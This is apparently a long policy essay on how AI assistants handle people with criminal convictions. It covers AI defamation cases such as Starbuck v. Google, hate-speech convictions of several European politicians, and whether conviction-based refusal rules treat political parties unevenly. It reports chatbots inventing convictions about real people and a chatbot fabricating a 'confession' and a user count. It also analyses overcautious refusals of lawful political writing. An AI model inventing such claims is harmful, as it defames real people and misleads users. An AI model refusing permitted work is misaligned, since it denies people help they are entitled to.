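Actual malice depends on what people at the company knew, and a complaint is the simplest way to inform them. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he told Google in 2023 that its Bard chatbot, later merged into Gemini, was linking him to a white supremacist. His lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools then generated between 14 August and 17 October. They include claims of a conviction for violating a restraining order, a conviction for assault in 2001 and a guilty plea after a shooting. Google does not argue that any of the statements is true.

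On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the particular people responsible for the statements acted with actual malice, not just that somebody at Google knew. Adams thought it possible that letters to Google had identified the same falsehoods and reached those people, and that they could have acted but did nothing. Google asked her to consider its disclaimers, but she had no evidence of their wording or who saw them.

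Adams also let Starbuck rely, for now, on the chatbot's statements about itself. According to its output, Google had deliberately engineered it to harm people whose politics the company's executives disliked, and it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Adams called the first theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before the parties exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, singled out this theory of actual malice as the remarkable part of the case. Volokh had already dismissed such admissions as "red herrings" in Reason (2025), and he is surely right, since a chatbot that invents convictions can also invent a confession and a user count. He took the letters much more seriously, because continuing to publish after notice might show actual malice.

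The Starbuck ruling gives little indication of who will win, because Delaware judges at this stage assume that the claimant's allegations are true and let a case go ahead as long as success is possible. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that Walters got past the same stage in Georgia but lost once both sides had produced their evidence. Starbuck's lawyer has accepted that it may be difficult to identify the two people who Starbuck says asked him about the accusations.

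It is also unclear how much a single complaint covers. A newspaper that receives a complaint knows which article to correct. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so a developer cannot tell from a letter about an invented assault that the next answer will contain an invented shooting. Keene says that he first complained to Google in May 2025 and that it apologised privately, but the errors he alleges change from murder to gun dealing over the following 16 months. Google can argue that each was a new and unforeseeable mistake. Keene answers that the company knew it had a problem with his name and could have withheld AI Overviews about him until it fixed the problem.

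The Munich court was stricter about what a company must do after a complaint. The publisher wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form. The publisher filled in the form, but eight days after its first complaint, a search still produced much the same text. The judges did not decide whether Google had any duty to check before it received a complaint. They held that after receiving one, it should have compared the Overview with the pages it drew on, even if the error was not obvious. By the time of the judgment, a new Overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, so a correction had been possible all along.

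### What an assistant must do, and what it may still write

Four duties follow for an assistant that mentions crimes, although no country imposes all of them in the same way. It should name the offence and the court accurately, because the inaccurate phrase "liable for rape" cost ABC $16 million. It should check that the record belongs to the person named and not to a namesake, a relative or a criminal the person helped catch. It should give the conviction's current status, since section 13 in England depends on a conviction that still stands and section 190 in Germany on one that is final. Its developer should correct a false statement once someone reports it, because the company can then no longer say it didn't know.

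Checking identity deserves the most effort. An assistant usually finds a conviction by name, and a name is weak evidence of identity. Before it connects a crime to someone, it should look for a second matching detail, such as an age, an employer or a town, in the same source as the conviction. Matching details in the assistant's own answer are no proof, since ChatGPT got Holmen's town and children right but the crime wrong. If the assistant finds no second detail in the source, it can say that a person of this name has a conviction and that it cannot tell whether this is the same person. For a private individual, it is better to leave the conviction out, because even that cautious sentence may start a rumour.

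None of these laws requires an assistant to refuse to write favourably about a convicted person. A poem in honour of R. Kelly cannot defame him, because praise does not damage his reputation. Defamation law also generally allows an assistant to give an accurate account of a conviction. The main exception is a spent conviction published with malice in England. German privacy law may also protect some former offenders from renewed publicity, as the Lebach case shows. US law protects satire that nobody could reasonably take for fact, as the Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), a case about a parody of a famous preacher.

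Text that favours one person can still defame another. Trump owed Carroll damages partly because he had called her account a hoax, and in January 2024 a second jury awarded her $83.3 million over earlier denials in which he accused her of lying. An assistant can write a campaign speech in which Trump says that the jury was wrong and that he will keep fighting the verdict. If the speech adds that Carroll made up the story for money, it repeats the kind of statement for which two juries have awarded her damages. The assistant should leave out that line and write the rest. It should do the same for any candidate who wants to call an accuser a liar without evidence.

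Defamation law doesn't protect people who are misled by a false statement that flatters its subject. If an assistant writes that a court cleared a convicted fraudster, the fraudster has no reason to sue, and investors who believe the statement can't sue for defamation because it didn't harm their reputations. They might have a claim under fraud or consumer law, but usually only after they have lost money. A developer that designed its assistant only to avoid defamation suits would therefore do little to stop it from inventing acquittals, though it would take care to prevent invented convictions.

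## What hate-speech convictions cover and what they do not

Hate-speech law protects groups defined by a trait such as race or religion, whereas defamation law protects individuals. Hate-speech convictions pose a special problem for AI assistants because the crime consisted of words. If an assistant writes a speech for a politician convicted over an earlier one, the new speech could repeat the offence, a risk that doesn't arise when it writes a speech for a convicted tax evader. Whether the conviction should limit what an assistant later writes about or for the politician depends on which words the court punished and why.

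### What prosecutors have to prove

| Law | What it punishes | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Criminal Code, section 130 | Inciting hatred or violence against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or part of the population, or attacking its members' dignity through insults | The words must be capable of disturbing the public peace |
| Germany, Criminal Code, section 86a | Publicly using the symbols or slogans of banned or former Nazi organisations | Reporting, art, research and teaching are exempt |
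| France, press law of 1881 | Publicly provoking discrimination, hatred or violence against people because of traits such as origin or religion, with separate offences of insult and defamation | Criticising a religion is lawful |
| Netherlands, Article 137c | Deliberately insulting a group in public because of its race, religion, sexual orientation or disability | The insult must be aimed at the people, not only at their beliefs |
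| Netherlands, Article 137d | Publicly inciting hatred, discrimination or violence against such a group | An insult alone is not enough |
| Finland, Criminal Code, chapter 11, section 10 | Publicly threatening, defaming or insulting a group because of such a trait | Courts must weigh freedom of expression and religion |
| England and Wales, Public Order Act 1986 | Threatening, abusive or insulting words that are intended or likely to stir up racial hatred | For religion and sexual orientation, the words must be threatening and the hatred intended |
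| Canada, Criminal Code, section 319 | Publicly inciting hatred in a way likely to cause a breach of the peace, or wilfully promoting hatred | Courts reserve "hatred" for extreme detestation |
| United States | No general offence | The First Amendment protects most hateful speech |

An insult can be enough for a conviction in France, the Netherlands and Finland, but English and Canadian prosecutors have to prove more than that. If a pamphlet calls homosexuality a disorder without threatening anyone, its author risks a fine in Finland but almost certainly commits no offence under the English Act.

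American law differs most from the rest. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a filmed rally about taking "revengeance" on the government. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Urging an audience to despise a group does not meet that test.

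Section 130 also covers Holocaust denial and approving, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule. Bavaria's highest administrative court, the Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), says that approving means endorsing the regime's human rights violations, glorifying means presenting them in a positive light, and justifying means defending them as necessary. Other section 130 cases depend a lot on whom the speaker meant. After a knife attack in June 2024, a Christian Democrat state politician wrote on X, "This rabble must get out of Germany." Particle.news' *CDU's Detlef Gürth Acquitted Again in Hate-Speech Case Over X Post* reports that in February a local judge acquitted him for the second time because the post was aimed at Afghan offenders and not at Afghans in general. Prosecutors had asked for a four-month suspended sentence.

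All the European countries in the table are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights usually decides only whether a punishment went too far, so it can accept a Finnish conviction without requiring England to punish the same words. It strongly protects politicians' speech, because they speak for their voters, but expects them to avoid language that fosters intolerance. In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009), it ruled by four votes to three that Belgium could punish a party leader over leaflets attacking immigrants, even though the leaflets did not call for violence. Belgian judges had sentenced him to 250 hours of community work and barred him from standing for office for ten years.

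### Four politicians and the words courts punished

On the night of the Dutch municipal elections in March 2014, Geert Wilders asked supporters in The Hague whether they wanted "more or fewer Moroccans" in their city and in the Netherlands. Courthouse News reports that they chanted "fewer, fewer" and he replied that he would arrange it.

Prosecutors charged Wilders under both Dutch articles. A district court convicted him in 2016 of group insult and inciting discrimination, but the appeal court acquitted him of incitement in September 2020. Sluiter (2020) called the acquittal remarkable in *Vrijspraak Wilders voor aanzetten tot haat en/of discriminatie wekt verbazing*. The appeal court also found no crime in an interview Wilders gave at a market. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that he was only describing how people he had met there voted.

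On 6 July 2021, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld Wilders's conviction for group insult and the decision to impose no penalty. The appeal court had taken into account that he has lived under police protection for years because of threats over his opinions. The Supreme Court accepted that politicians must be able to raise matters of general interest even when they offend people. It objected to the form of his remarks, which it called "unnecessarily offensive", according to DutchNews.nl (2021). The judges also said that he spoke of "Moroccans" without nuance or any distinction based on behaviour, according to a passage of their reasoning quoted by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. None of these courts held that proposing less immigration is a crime.

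Éric Zemmour, then a journalist and later a politician, said on French television in September 2016 that Muslims should be given "the choice between Islam and France" and that France had been living through an invasion for thirty years. A Paris court fined him €5,000 for provoking discrimination and hatred. The appeal court upheld the conviction for only some of the passages and reduced the fine to €3,000. France's Court of Cassation confirmed that result in 2019, and in *Zemmour v. France* (2022) the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of his freedom of expression. Other prosecutions of Zemmour have ended in convictions and acquittals, so a biographer has to say which case they mean.

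Björn Höcke leads the group of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) in Thuringia's state parliament. In May 2021 he ended a 22-minute campaign speech with "Everything for our homeland, everything for Saxony-Anhalt, everything for Germany!" The last phrase, "Alles für Deutschland", was a slogan of the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, which engraved it on its daggers. In December 2023, when he already faced a charge over the speech, he told an audience in Gera about the case. He repeated the first two phrases, then said "everything for..." and gestured to the crowd, some of whom shouted "Germany".

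A court in Halle fined Höcke €13,000 for the first speech and €16,900 for the second. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025) rejected both appeals on 20 August 2025, making the convictions final. He was convicted on every charge, but neither conviction is for inciting hatred. The court said that the slogan's content could be considered harmless in itself, and that the crime was using a Nazi organisation's sign in public. An assistant should therefore write that Höcke has two convictions for using a banned Nazi slogan, and should not call them hate-speech convictions.

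Päivi Räsänen, a Finnish Christian Democrat MP and doctor, wrote a booklet in 2004 that called homosexuality a disorder of psychosexual development and a sexual deviation. Two lower courts acquitted her, but on 26 March 2026 Finland's Supreme Court convicted her of agitation against a population group for keeping those claims online between November 2019 and January 2022. Prosecutors had not charged her over the printed booklet. According to the official summary of the judgment, *KKO:2026:27* (2026), the judges thought her being an MP with medical training made the claims potentially more harmful. Two of the five judges would have acquitted her.

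The Finnish judges cleared other passages in the same booklet. They also acquitted Räsänen over a social media post that criticised the Lutheran Church for supporting Helsinki Pride, quoted Bible verses and used the words "shame" and "sin". The post was part of a debate about how the Church should interpret scripture, and the court set a high threshold for punishing anyone in such a debate. Prosecutors had already dropped a charge over a radio discussion, Gript reports. Her fine was €1,800, according to Idema's *Finland's Supreme Court delivers verdict in Päivi Räsänen case* (2026), and the court ordered her to take down only the unlawful passages. Christian Daily International's *Finnish politician takes battle over 'hate speech' to European Court* (2026) reports that she took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in July. The application does not suspend the conviction, which is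 final in Finland.

Each court punished only particular statements by the politician, sometimes leaving others on the same page unpunished. Published accounts often omit that detail. NL Times' *Wilders says The Netherlands is corrupt, rule of law is bankrupt* (2021) reported that the Supreme Court had upheld a verdict against Wilders for "inciting hatred and violence", although the appeal court had acquitted him of incitement. Law and Pluralism's *Finnish Supreme Court, 2026:27, 26 March 2026*, an academic note, calls Räsänen's offence "incitement to hatred", but the court convicted her of insulting a group. ADF International, which supported her defence, quotes the judgment as accepting that her text did not incite violence. An assistant that learns from such reports will repeat their mistakes unless it checks the court's own summary.

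### Four kinds of request

A user might ask an assistant to endorse the words that led to the conviction, quote them, write something new about the same policy, or write about an unrelated subject. Germany and the United States show the clearest contrast in hate-speech law.

| Request | Germany | United States | How firm is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the punished words | A crime to publish, in the case of Höcke's slogan | Lawful | Very firm for the slogan, less so for insults |
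| Quote them in a report or criticism | Lawful if the reporting is genuine | Lawful | Firm, except for campaign texts |
| Write a new speech on the same policy | Lawful unless the new words break the law | Lawful | Firm on the policy, less firm on harsh wording |
| Write on an unrelated subject | Lawful | Lawful | Very firm |

Suppose a user in Leipzig asks for an election leaflet that ends with Höcke's slogan. The user would commit an offence by publishing it if they knew where the slogan came from. The BGH held that it makes no difference whether the public recognises the phrase or whether other groups have used it innocently. It is less clear whether the assistant's developer would also be liable, because section 86a concerns public use and distribution, and a reply in a private chat reaches one person. The developer faces a greater legal risk if the chatbot posts its replies publicly,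 as Grok does on X.

The law on endorsing an insult is less settled. A Finn who published a leaflet repeating Räsänen's medical claims as fact would risk prosecution, but Räsänen lost her case by a single vote, and the European Court of Human Rights may still rule in her favor. An American could publish the same leaflet or the slogan without legal risk. An assistant may still decline to write the leaflet or the slogan under its developer's general rules on hateful content, which apply to every user.

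A biography that reports Höcke's convictions can print the slogan, even in Germany. Readers need the words to judge how serious the offence was, and if an assistant writes only "a banned phrase", they may imagine something worse or milder. Satire also has some protection. The judges in Halle looked for irony, art or criticism in Höcke's use of the slogan and found none, so a sketch that clearly mocks him for using it is probably lawful.

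The exception for reporting is much weaker when a campaigner relies on it. In its ruling on the Gera speech, the BGH accepted that someone may repeat a banned slogan when informing the public about a trial, including their own. But Höcke had mentioned his trial only as a pretext and wanted the crowd to finish the phrase. If a user asks for a rally speech in which the candidate "quotes" the slogan while complaining about the verdict, the assistant should describe the case without the slogan.

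An assistant is most likely to refuse by mistake when asked to write a new speech on the same policy, because the subject resembles the offence. Höcke's speech in Gera lasted about 40 minutes and dealt mainly with asylum and immigration. The court punished him for what happened near the end, not for his views on asylum. An assistant can therefore write a speech for him, or for Wilders, that calls for lower immigration quotas, faster asylum decisions or the deportation of foreigners who commit serious crimes.

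The Dutch and Finnish rulings offer some guidance on wording. In the Netherlands, a speech about people who have broken the law, or about the number of visas, is much safer than one about "Moroccans". In Finland, a new article arguing from scripture against the Church's support for Pride would resemble the post the court cleared, while one that presents homosexuality as a medical disorder would resemble the passages it punished. These are only comparisons, and a prosecutor may see a new text differently. The German post about "this rabble" led to two trials, though both ended in acquittal.

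A conviction has almost no legal bearing on a text about something unrelated to the offence. These laws do not prevent anyone from writing Wilders a speech on pensions, Räsänen a birthday poem or Zemmour a review of his latest book. A court can restrict the convicted person, as the Belgian judges did when they barred Féret from standing for election, but that does not make it unlawful for others to write about or praise him.

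### Does a conviction predict the next speech?

Supporters of a person-based rule can accept all this and still argue that a conviction is evidence of how someone will use a new text. Höcke is a good example. He repeated the slogan in Gera while awaiting trial for using it, at an AfD event in May 2025, and in Thuringia's parliament on 4 February 2026, after both convictions had become final. The judges in Halle also cited a book in which he argued that "smaller advances" were needed to re-establish expressions from the Nazi period. Wilders said after losing his appeal that he would not take back his words. A speechwriter who knew this would have good reason to be wary.

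German courts faced almost exactly this question in February 2026. The Bavarian municipality of Seybothenreuth had rented its hall to the AfD for a campaign event. When it learned that Höcke would speak, it told the party that the event could go ahead only without him. An administrative court in Bayreuth upheld the ban. It found that he was likely to express approval of Nazi rule or say something antisemitic, partly because he had kept repeating the slogan when he knew it was a crime.

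The Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof lifted the ban the next day. It considered the speeches behind his convictions too old to show what he would say now, and the repeat in May 2025 had come before the convictions were final. The court also noted that the latest repeat was in parliament, where members have legal protection for what they say, whereas at a rally he would have to expect another conviction. But it warned that it would probably assess the risk differently if he made a similar remark about his conviction at a campaign event. On the same day, the Verwaltungsgericht Augsburg (2026) lifted a similar ban in another town. It agreed that his two convictions gave cause for concern but did not find a high probability of new offences at that event.

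These judges applied a strict constitutional test for state bans, which does not bind a private company, so a developer could lawfully refuse Höcke on much weaker evidence. But a developer has less need to predict what he will say. The municipality had to decide without knowing what would be in his speech, while an assistant can read a draft and remove the slogan before handing it over.

A content check would not stop Höcke from adding the slogan when he delivers the speech, but neither would refusing to help him, since he could add it to a speech someone else wrote. A simple filter would also have missed the Gera speech, because he never said the slogan's last word. The conviction is useful background here, because an assistant familiar with the Gera case can recognise "everything for our homeland, everything for Thuringia, everything for..." as an invitation for the crowd to finish the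 slogan. It should decline to write that line for any candidate, convicted or not.

A speech can encourage contempt for a group even when every sentence in it is lawful, and this case is harder to deal with. A content check that looks for punishable phrases would miss such a speech. A rule against writing for Höcke would block his request, but it would stop only the few politicians whom a court has already punished, and an ally with a clean record could order the same speech. A developer that wants to prevent this harm still has to judge content, but it has to judge the speech as a whole, as the Finnish court judged Räsänen's post.

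### Whose law should an assistant follow?

A user in Ohio may ask an assistant to write about someone in Finland for readers in both places. The worst choice is for the assistant to follow the law of the subject's country. Under that rule, Finnish law would apply to an American student's essay defending Räsänen's booklet, although the essay is lawful where the student lives. A user in Leipzig could get a leaflet for an American candidate with the SA slogan on it, because American law allows it.

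The user's law makes more sense, since the user will usually publish the text at home and face any charge there. An early precedent for this approach dates from 2000, when a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses. The user's location is still an imperfect guide, because a user in Berlin may be writing for a magazine in New York. An assistant should therefore go by the place of publication, which it can often learn from the request.

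Following local law everywhere would also make developers help enforce bad laws. Russia punishes people for "discrediting" its army, and Thailand imprisons people for insulting the king. If a company obeys section 86a in Germany simply because it is the law, it has no principled reason to help a Russian write an anti-war poem.

A single global rule avoids that problem but creates others. If the developer adopts the strictest law, a Finnish ruling decided by one vote would limit what the assistant helps Americans write about homosexuality. If it adopts American law, its assistant will write leaflets that could get a German user convicted. A global rule may not satisfy courts either. In a 2019 case about insults to an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a post worldwide.

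The most defensible arrangement is a global rule with a short list of local exceptions. The global rule would apply the developer's own limits on hateful text to everyone. A local exception would apply only when a text endorses words that a country forbids and the user plans to publish it there. The assistant would openly give the reason: "Using this slogan publicly can be a crime in Germany, so I have ended the leaflet differently." The developer would have to decide which countries' laws justify an exception. Independent courts and real protection for political opposition are reasonable criteria, but people can disagree about how to apply them, so the developer should publish its list.

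An assistant should give the same facts about a conviction in every country. Users in Ohio and Helsinki who ask about Räsänen should both learn which claims the court punished, which it cleared, and that she has applied to the European Court of Human Rights. If the assistant cannot tell where a user plans to publish text endorsing the punished claims, it can apply the global rule and mention that publishing them in Finland could be an offence.

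## Whether convictions are a fair and non-partisan basis for a rule

One argument for refusing requests because of a conviction is that a verdict is neutral, since a court has already judged the person and the developer doesn't have to. This is reasonable for most burglars but much less safe for politicians, because their opponents may appoint the prosecutors or write the criminal law, and their allies may grant the pardons.

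### Convictions that other authorities rejected

In July 2017 a Brazilian judge, Sérgio Moro, convicted the former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of corruption and money laundering over a seaside apartment. An appeal court upheld the conviction, and electoral judges then kept Lula out of the 2018 presidential election while he was leading the polls. Jair Bolsonaro won that election and made Moro his justice minister. In March 2021 a Supreme Court justice annulled Lula's convictions in this case and one other because the Curitiba court that tried him lacked jurisdiction. The Supreme Court also ruled that Moro had been biased. No court acquitted Lula on the evidence or convicted him again, and he won the presidency in 2022.

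During Brazil's 2018 presidential campaign, an assistant that refused to praise convicted people would have turned down Lula's supporters while helping Bolsonaro's. Lifting the refusal when the Supreme Court annulled Lula's convictions in 2021 would have been too late to affect that election. Brazil was a democracy with working appeal courts, so a developer would have had little reason to distrust the verdict before it was annulled.

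Russia's cases against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny were easier to doubt. In 2013 a court convicted him of embezzling timber from a state company. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2016 that the Russian courts had punished conduct indistinguishable from ordinary business. Russia's Supreme Court overturned the conviction, but a retrial in 2017 ended in the same five-year suspended sentence. Election officials used it to keep him off the 2018 presidential ballot. The European court also found his separate 2014 fraud conviction arbitrary. Russia still jailed him in 2021 under the sentence from that conviction, and he died in an Arctic prison in February 2024.

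Russian courts convicted Alexei Navalny of fraud more than once. An assistant that relied on Russian court records would have refused to write a tribute to him but agreed to write one to the officials who jailed him.

Jimmy Lai founded Apple Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper that criticised the Chinese government. In December 2025 three judges, without a jury, convicted him of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious material, and in February 2026 they sentenced him to 20 years. Hong Kong's government says the case had nothing to do with press freedom. Lai's supporters dispute some of the judges' findings, but they mainly object to the law itself, which makes it a crime to ask foreign governments for sanctions, and better evidence would not resolve that objection. An American who asks a foreign parliament to sanction the United States is usually just taking part in politics.

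Presidents can also change who counts as convicted. On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump pardoned about 1,500 people over the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, commuted 14 sentences and ordered prosecutors to drop the pending cases. Some of these people had assaulted police officers, while others had only walked through the building. Trump's proclamation called the prosecutions "a grave national injustice". Seven weeks earlier Joe Biden had pardoned his son Hunter, whom a jury had convicted of gun offences and who had pleaded guilty to tax offences. Biden also said the prosecution had been unfair.

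A developer with a conviction rule has to decide whether a pardon ends the refusal. If it does, an assistant may write a poem praising a man who beat a police officer, because the candidate he supported later won an election and pardoned him. If it doesn't, the assistant will treat Carl Buck, an innocent man whom Lyndon Johnson pardoned because of his innocence, like any other offender. Considering the president's reasons for a pardon would settle Buck's case, but Trump and Biden also gave reasons for theirs, and most Americans believe only one of the two presidents.

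### Three disputed verdicts in democracies

In March 2025 a Paris court convicted Marine Le Pen, who leads the far-right National Rally in the French parliament, of embezzling European Parliament money to pay assistants who did not do the work. According to Xinhua's *Paris appeal court upholds guilty conviction of far-right leader Marine Le Pen* (2026), the court barred her from public office for five years with immediate effect, which ruled her out of the 2027 presidential election. On 7 July 2026 an appeal court upheld the conviction but cut the ban to 45 months, 30 of them suspended. The other 15 months had already passed, so she can run. The court also cut her sentence from four years to three, one of which she would serve outside prison with an electronic monitor. She said that day she would run despite the monitor, according to Durango Herald's *Le Pen says she'll run for French presidency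 next year* (2026).

Le Pen called the first verdict a political decision. Even Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a left-wing rival, said that removing an elected politician should be up to the people. Euronews' *Paris court clears way for Le Pen presidential bid* (2026) reports that at the appeal trial she denied that her party had a system for embezzling the money and said it had acted in good faith. Her lawyers also argue that the offence does not apply to members of the European Parliament because it appears in a part of the criminal code about crimes against the nation.

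Defenders of the verdict can point out that two courts rejected this argument. In 2024 a Paris court had also convicted several colleagues of the centrist François Bayrou over their party's use of European Parliament assistants, though it acquitted Bayrou. The appeal ruling is the best evidence against a plot to keep Le Pen off the ballot, because it allowed her to run.

Marine Le Pen's conviction is not final because she has appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Her appeal suspends her sentence, and prosecutors chose not to appeal, according to RTL's *Procès RN* (2026). A lawyer interviewed in LCP's *Pourvoi en cassation de Marine Le Pen* explains that this court checks only whether the judges applied the law correctly, and that Le Pen counts as innocent until the conviction is irrevocable. RTL's *Procès des assistants parlementaires du RN* (2026) reports that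 the court will consider her constitutional objections on 16 December. It may rule on the whole appeal by early April 2027, before the first round of the election, according to LCP's *Pourvoi de Marine Le Pen*.

Nicolas Sarkozy, France's president from 2007 to 2012, is harder to summarise because he has three convictions. Two are final, one for corruption involving a magistrate and one for illegally financing his failed 2012 campaign. The third is for criminal conspiracy, over attempts to obtain money for his 2007 campaign from the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. ABC News' *Paris court upholds Sarkozy’s 5-year prison sentence in Libya funding case* (2026) reports that an appeal court upheld this conviction and his five-year prison sentence on 30 November 2026. The judges said he had "played a leading role" and made sure his aides went to Libya to ask for support.

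Sarkozy said after his first trial that the hatred against him had no limits. His lawyer says that no Libyan money reached his campaign or his own pocket, and the judges at that trial had not established that it reached the campaign. The conspiracy offence does not require that it did, because it punishes people for preparing a crime together, even if the plan fails. According to The Irish Times' *Paris court upholds Sarkozy’s conspiracy conviction, finds him not guilty of corruption* (2026), the appeal judges found him not guilty of corruption, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted to convict him at any cost.

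The anti-corruption groups Sherpa, Anticor and Transparency International France welcomed the ruling, which Sherpa's *Sarkozy-Libya* (2026) calls historic for democracy. *Sarkozy’s five-year jail term over Libya funding scandal upheld by appeals court* (Rose, 2026) reports that Sarkozy will not go to prison immediately and that his lawyer has promised to take the case to France's highest court. An assistant can therefore write that Sarkozy has a final conviction for corruption, but not that a court found him guilty of corruption over Libya.

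In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Jair Bolsonaro of attempting a coup after he lost the 2022 election to Lula, and of four related offences. Prosecutors alleged a plan to kill Lula (ABC News, *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence*, 2026). Bolsonaro is serving his 27-year sentence at home because of poor health. His allies have long called the prosecutions politically motivated, and the Trump administration punished Brazil with tariffs.

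Some of the complaints about Bolsonaro's trial are serious. Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who oversaw the case, was an alleged target of the plot. Two others on the panel of five had worked for Lula, one as his lawyer and the other, Flávio Dino, as his justice minister. One justice voted to acquit and said the court had no jurisdiction, the same ground on which Lula's convictions had been annulled. But the other four justices found the charges proved, and former heads of the army and air force had testified that Bolsonaro discussed emergency measures with them to stay in power.

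The latest ruling is also evidence against the idea that these justices simply want to punish Bolsonaro. Brazil's Congress overrode Lula's veto to enact a law that changes how courts add up sentences for crimes against democracy. On 6 December 2026 Dino cast the deciding sixth vote to uphold the law, joining Moraes and four others, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Brazil Supreme Court backs law that could slash Bolsonaro’s prison sentence* (2026), which republished an Al Jazeera report. The justices can change their votes until 15 December. The law leaves Bolsonaro's conviction in place, and The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) reports that nobody yet knows how much it might shorten his sentence.

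These three verdicts look much sounder than Navalny's. In each case, judges heard a real defence, and later rulings went partly in the defendant's favour. But a developer who refuses to help Le Pen's supporters because of her conviction still takes a side, during an election, on a question that divides French voters.

### Choosing which courts to trust

A developer could keep its conviction rule but ignore verdicts from untrustworthy courts. Most people would exclude Navalny's convictions, and many would exclude Lai's. The developer would then need a way to decide which courts to trust.

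A developer deciding which countries' convictions to accept could start with published rankings. The World Justice Project, an American research organisation, scores countries on the rule of law. In its 2024 index Hong Kong came 23rd out of 142, the United States 26th and Brazil about 80th. A developer that trusted only the top 30 would therefore accept Jimmy Lai's conviction and reject Bolsonaro's. The index can be accurate and still be a poor guide to such cases, because it measures a whole legal system, including things such as corruption and public order, on which Hong Kong does well. A system that handles contract disputes and thefts fairly may still mistreat a dissident.

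Waiting for a higher or international court to review each case would be more precise but very slow. The European Court of Human Rights took more than two and a half years to reject Navalny's first conviction, and Brazil's Supreme Court took nearly four to annul Lula's. Hong Kong and New York have no equivalent of the European court.

The developer could instead count only final convictions. That would respect the presumption of innocence in France, and it would exclude Trump's New York conviction while his appeal continues. But if the Court of Cassation rejected Le Pen's appeal in early April, an assistant that had written speeches for her supporters all winter would have to stop just before the vote. A politician with good lawyers could also delay a final conviction for years.

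Whichever method it chose, the developer would have to explain why it accepted one country's court rulings and not another's. That would mean judging the courts, when it had wanted to avoid judging the politicians they tried. Trump's supporters would ask why New York was on the list, since an elected Democrat had prosecuted him there. Bolsonaro's supporters would ask why Brazil was on it.

Supporters of refusal can reply that developers already make such judgements. An assistant treats a Reuters report as more reliable than a Russian government press release, and few people call that an abuse of power. This is a fair point, but an assistant that only reports a conviction can attribute the disputed part: "Russian courts convicted Navalny of embezzlement, and the European Court of Human Rights found the conviction arbitrary." It can't do that when deciding whether to write a poem, because it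 has to either write the poem or refuse.

The reliability problem is also smaller for crimes unrelated to politics. Hardly anyone thinks prosecutors charged R. Kelly to influence an election. A developer could limit its rule to serious violent and sexual offences, since most public figures convicted of these are not politicians. Exempting all politicians would avoid most of these disputes, but the rule would then treat the most powerful people more leniently than other public figures.

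### A rule that never mentions party

Suppose every verdict were correct. A conviction rule could still affect one party much more than another, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical example, two parties have 200 public figures each. Courts have convicted ten from the first party and four from the second. Users ask an assistant for poems praising these 400 people, with requests spread evenly within each party. The assistant refuses every poem about someone with a conviction. It also refuses 2 per cent of the other poems for unrelated reasons, such as a misfiring filter.

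For the first party, 5 per cent of requests concern convicted people, and the assistant refuses all of these. It also refuses 2 per cent of the remaining requests, which adds 1.9 per cent, for a total of 6.9 per cent. For the second party, 2 per cent of requests concern convicted people, and refusals among the rest add 1.96 per cent, for a total of 3.96 per cent. The assistant therefore refuses the first party's supporters about 1.7 times as often, even though the company's rule doesn't mention parties.

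In practice, users ask about famous people far more than obscure ones. If one convicted figure draws 60 per cent of the requests about the first party, the assistant refuses all of those and about 6 per cent of the rest, or about 63 per cent overall.

| Invented scenario | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| No conviction rule | 2% | 2% |
| Conviction rule, requests spread evenly | 6.9% | 3.96% |
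| Conviction rule, one convicted figure draws 60% of the first party's requests | About 63% | 3.96% |
| The same, after an appeal court overturns that figure's conviction | About 3.8% | 3.96% |

In the last row, one appeal ruling has cut the first party's refusal rate from about 63 per cent to under 4, slightly below the second party's. Nine of the first party's figures still have convictions, against four in the second, but the number of convictions matters little when most requests about a party concern one person. A developer with this rule would let the outcome of one court case determine how its assistant treats a whole party.

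People disagree about whether the 63 per cent is bias. Some argue it isn't, because the assistant treats every convicted person alike. If one party keeps choosing people who commit crimes, its supporters should expect more refusals, just as a football team that fouls more gets more red cards. On this view, a developer that relaxed the rule to equalise the numbers would be the one acting politically.

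The football comparison works only if the referee watches both teams equally closely. Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, and a party in power may protect its own people. A party may also have more convicted members because it has more members in offices where they can steal. So the difference between ten and four could reflect conduct, enforcement or opportunity, and the developer can't tell which from the court records.

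In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that required a school diploma and test scores for its better jobs, which excluded many more Black workers than white ones. The Court held that the company could not keep these requirements without showing that they were related to the work, even if it had not intended to discriminate. The employment law behind the ruling does not protect political parties, but a developer can apply the same reasoning by asking what a refusal achieves and whether a rule with less uneven effects could achieve it too.

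Refusing to write a poem in praise of a man convicted of raping children may spare his victims further distress. It is harder to see who benefits when an assistant refuses to write a birthday poem for Marine Le Pen. If the aim is to stop readers from being misled about her conviction, a rule against false or misleading statements does that directly. So for most political offences, a rule based on convictions has little benefit to justify its unequal effect.

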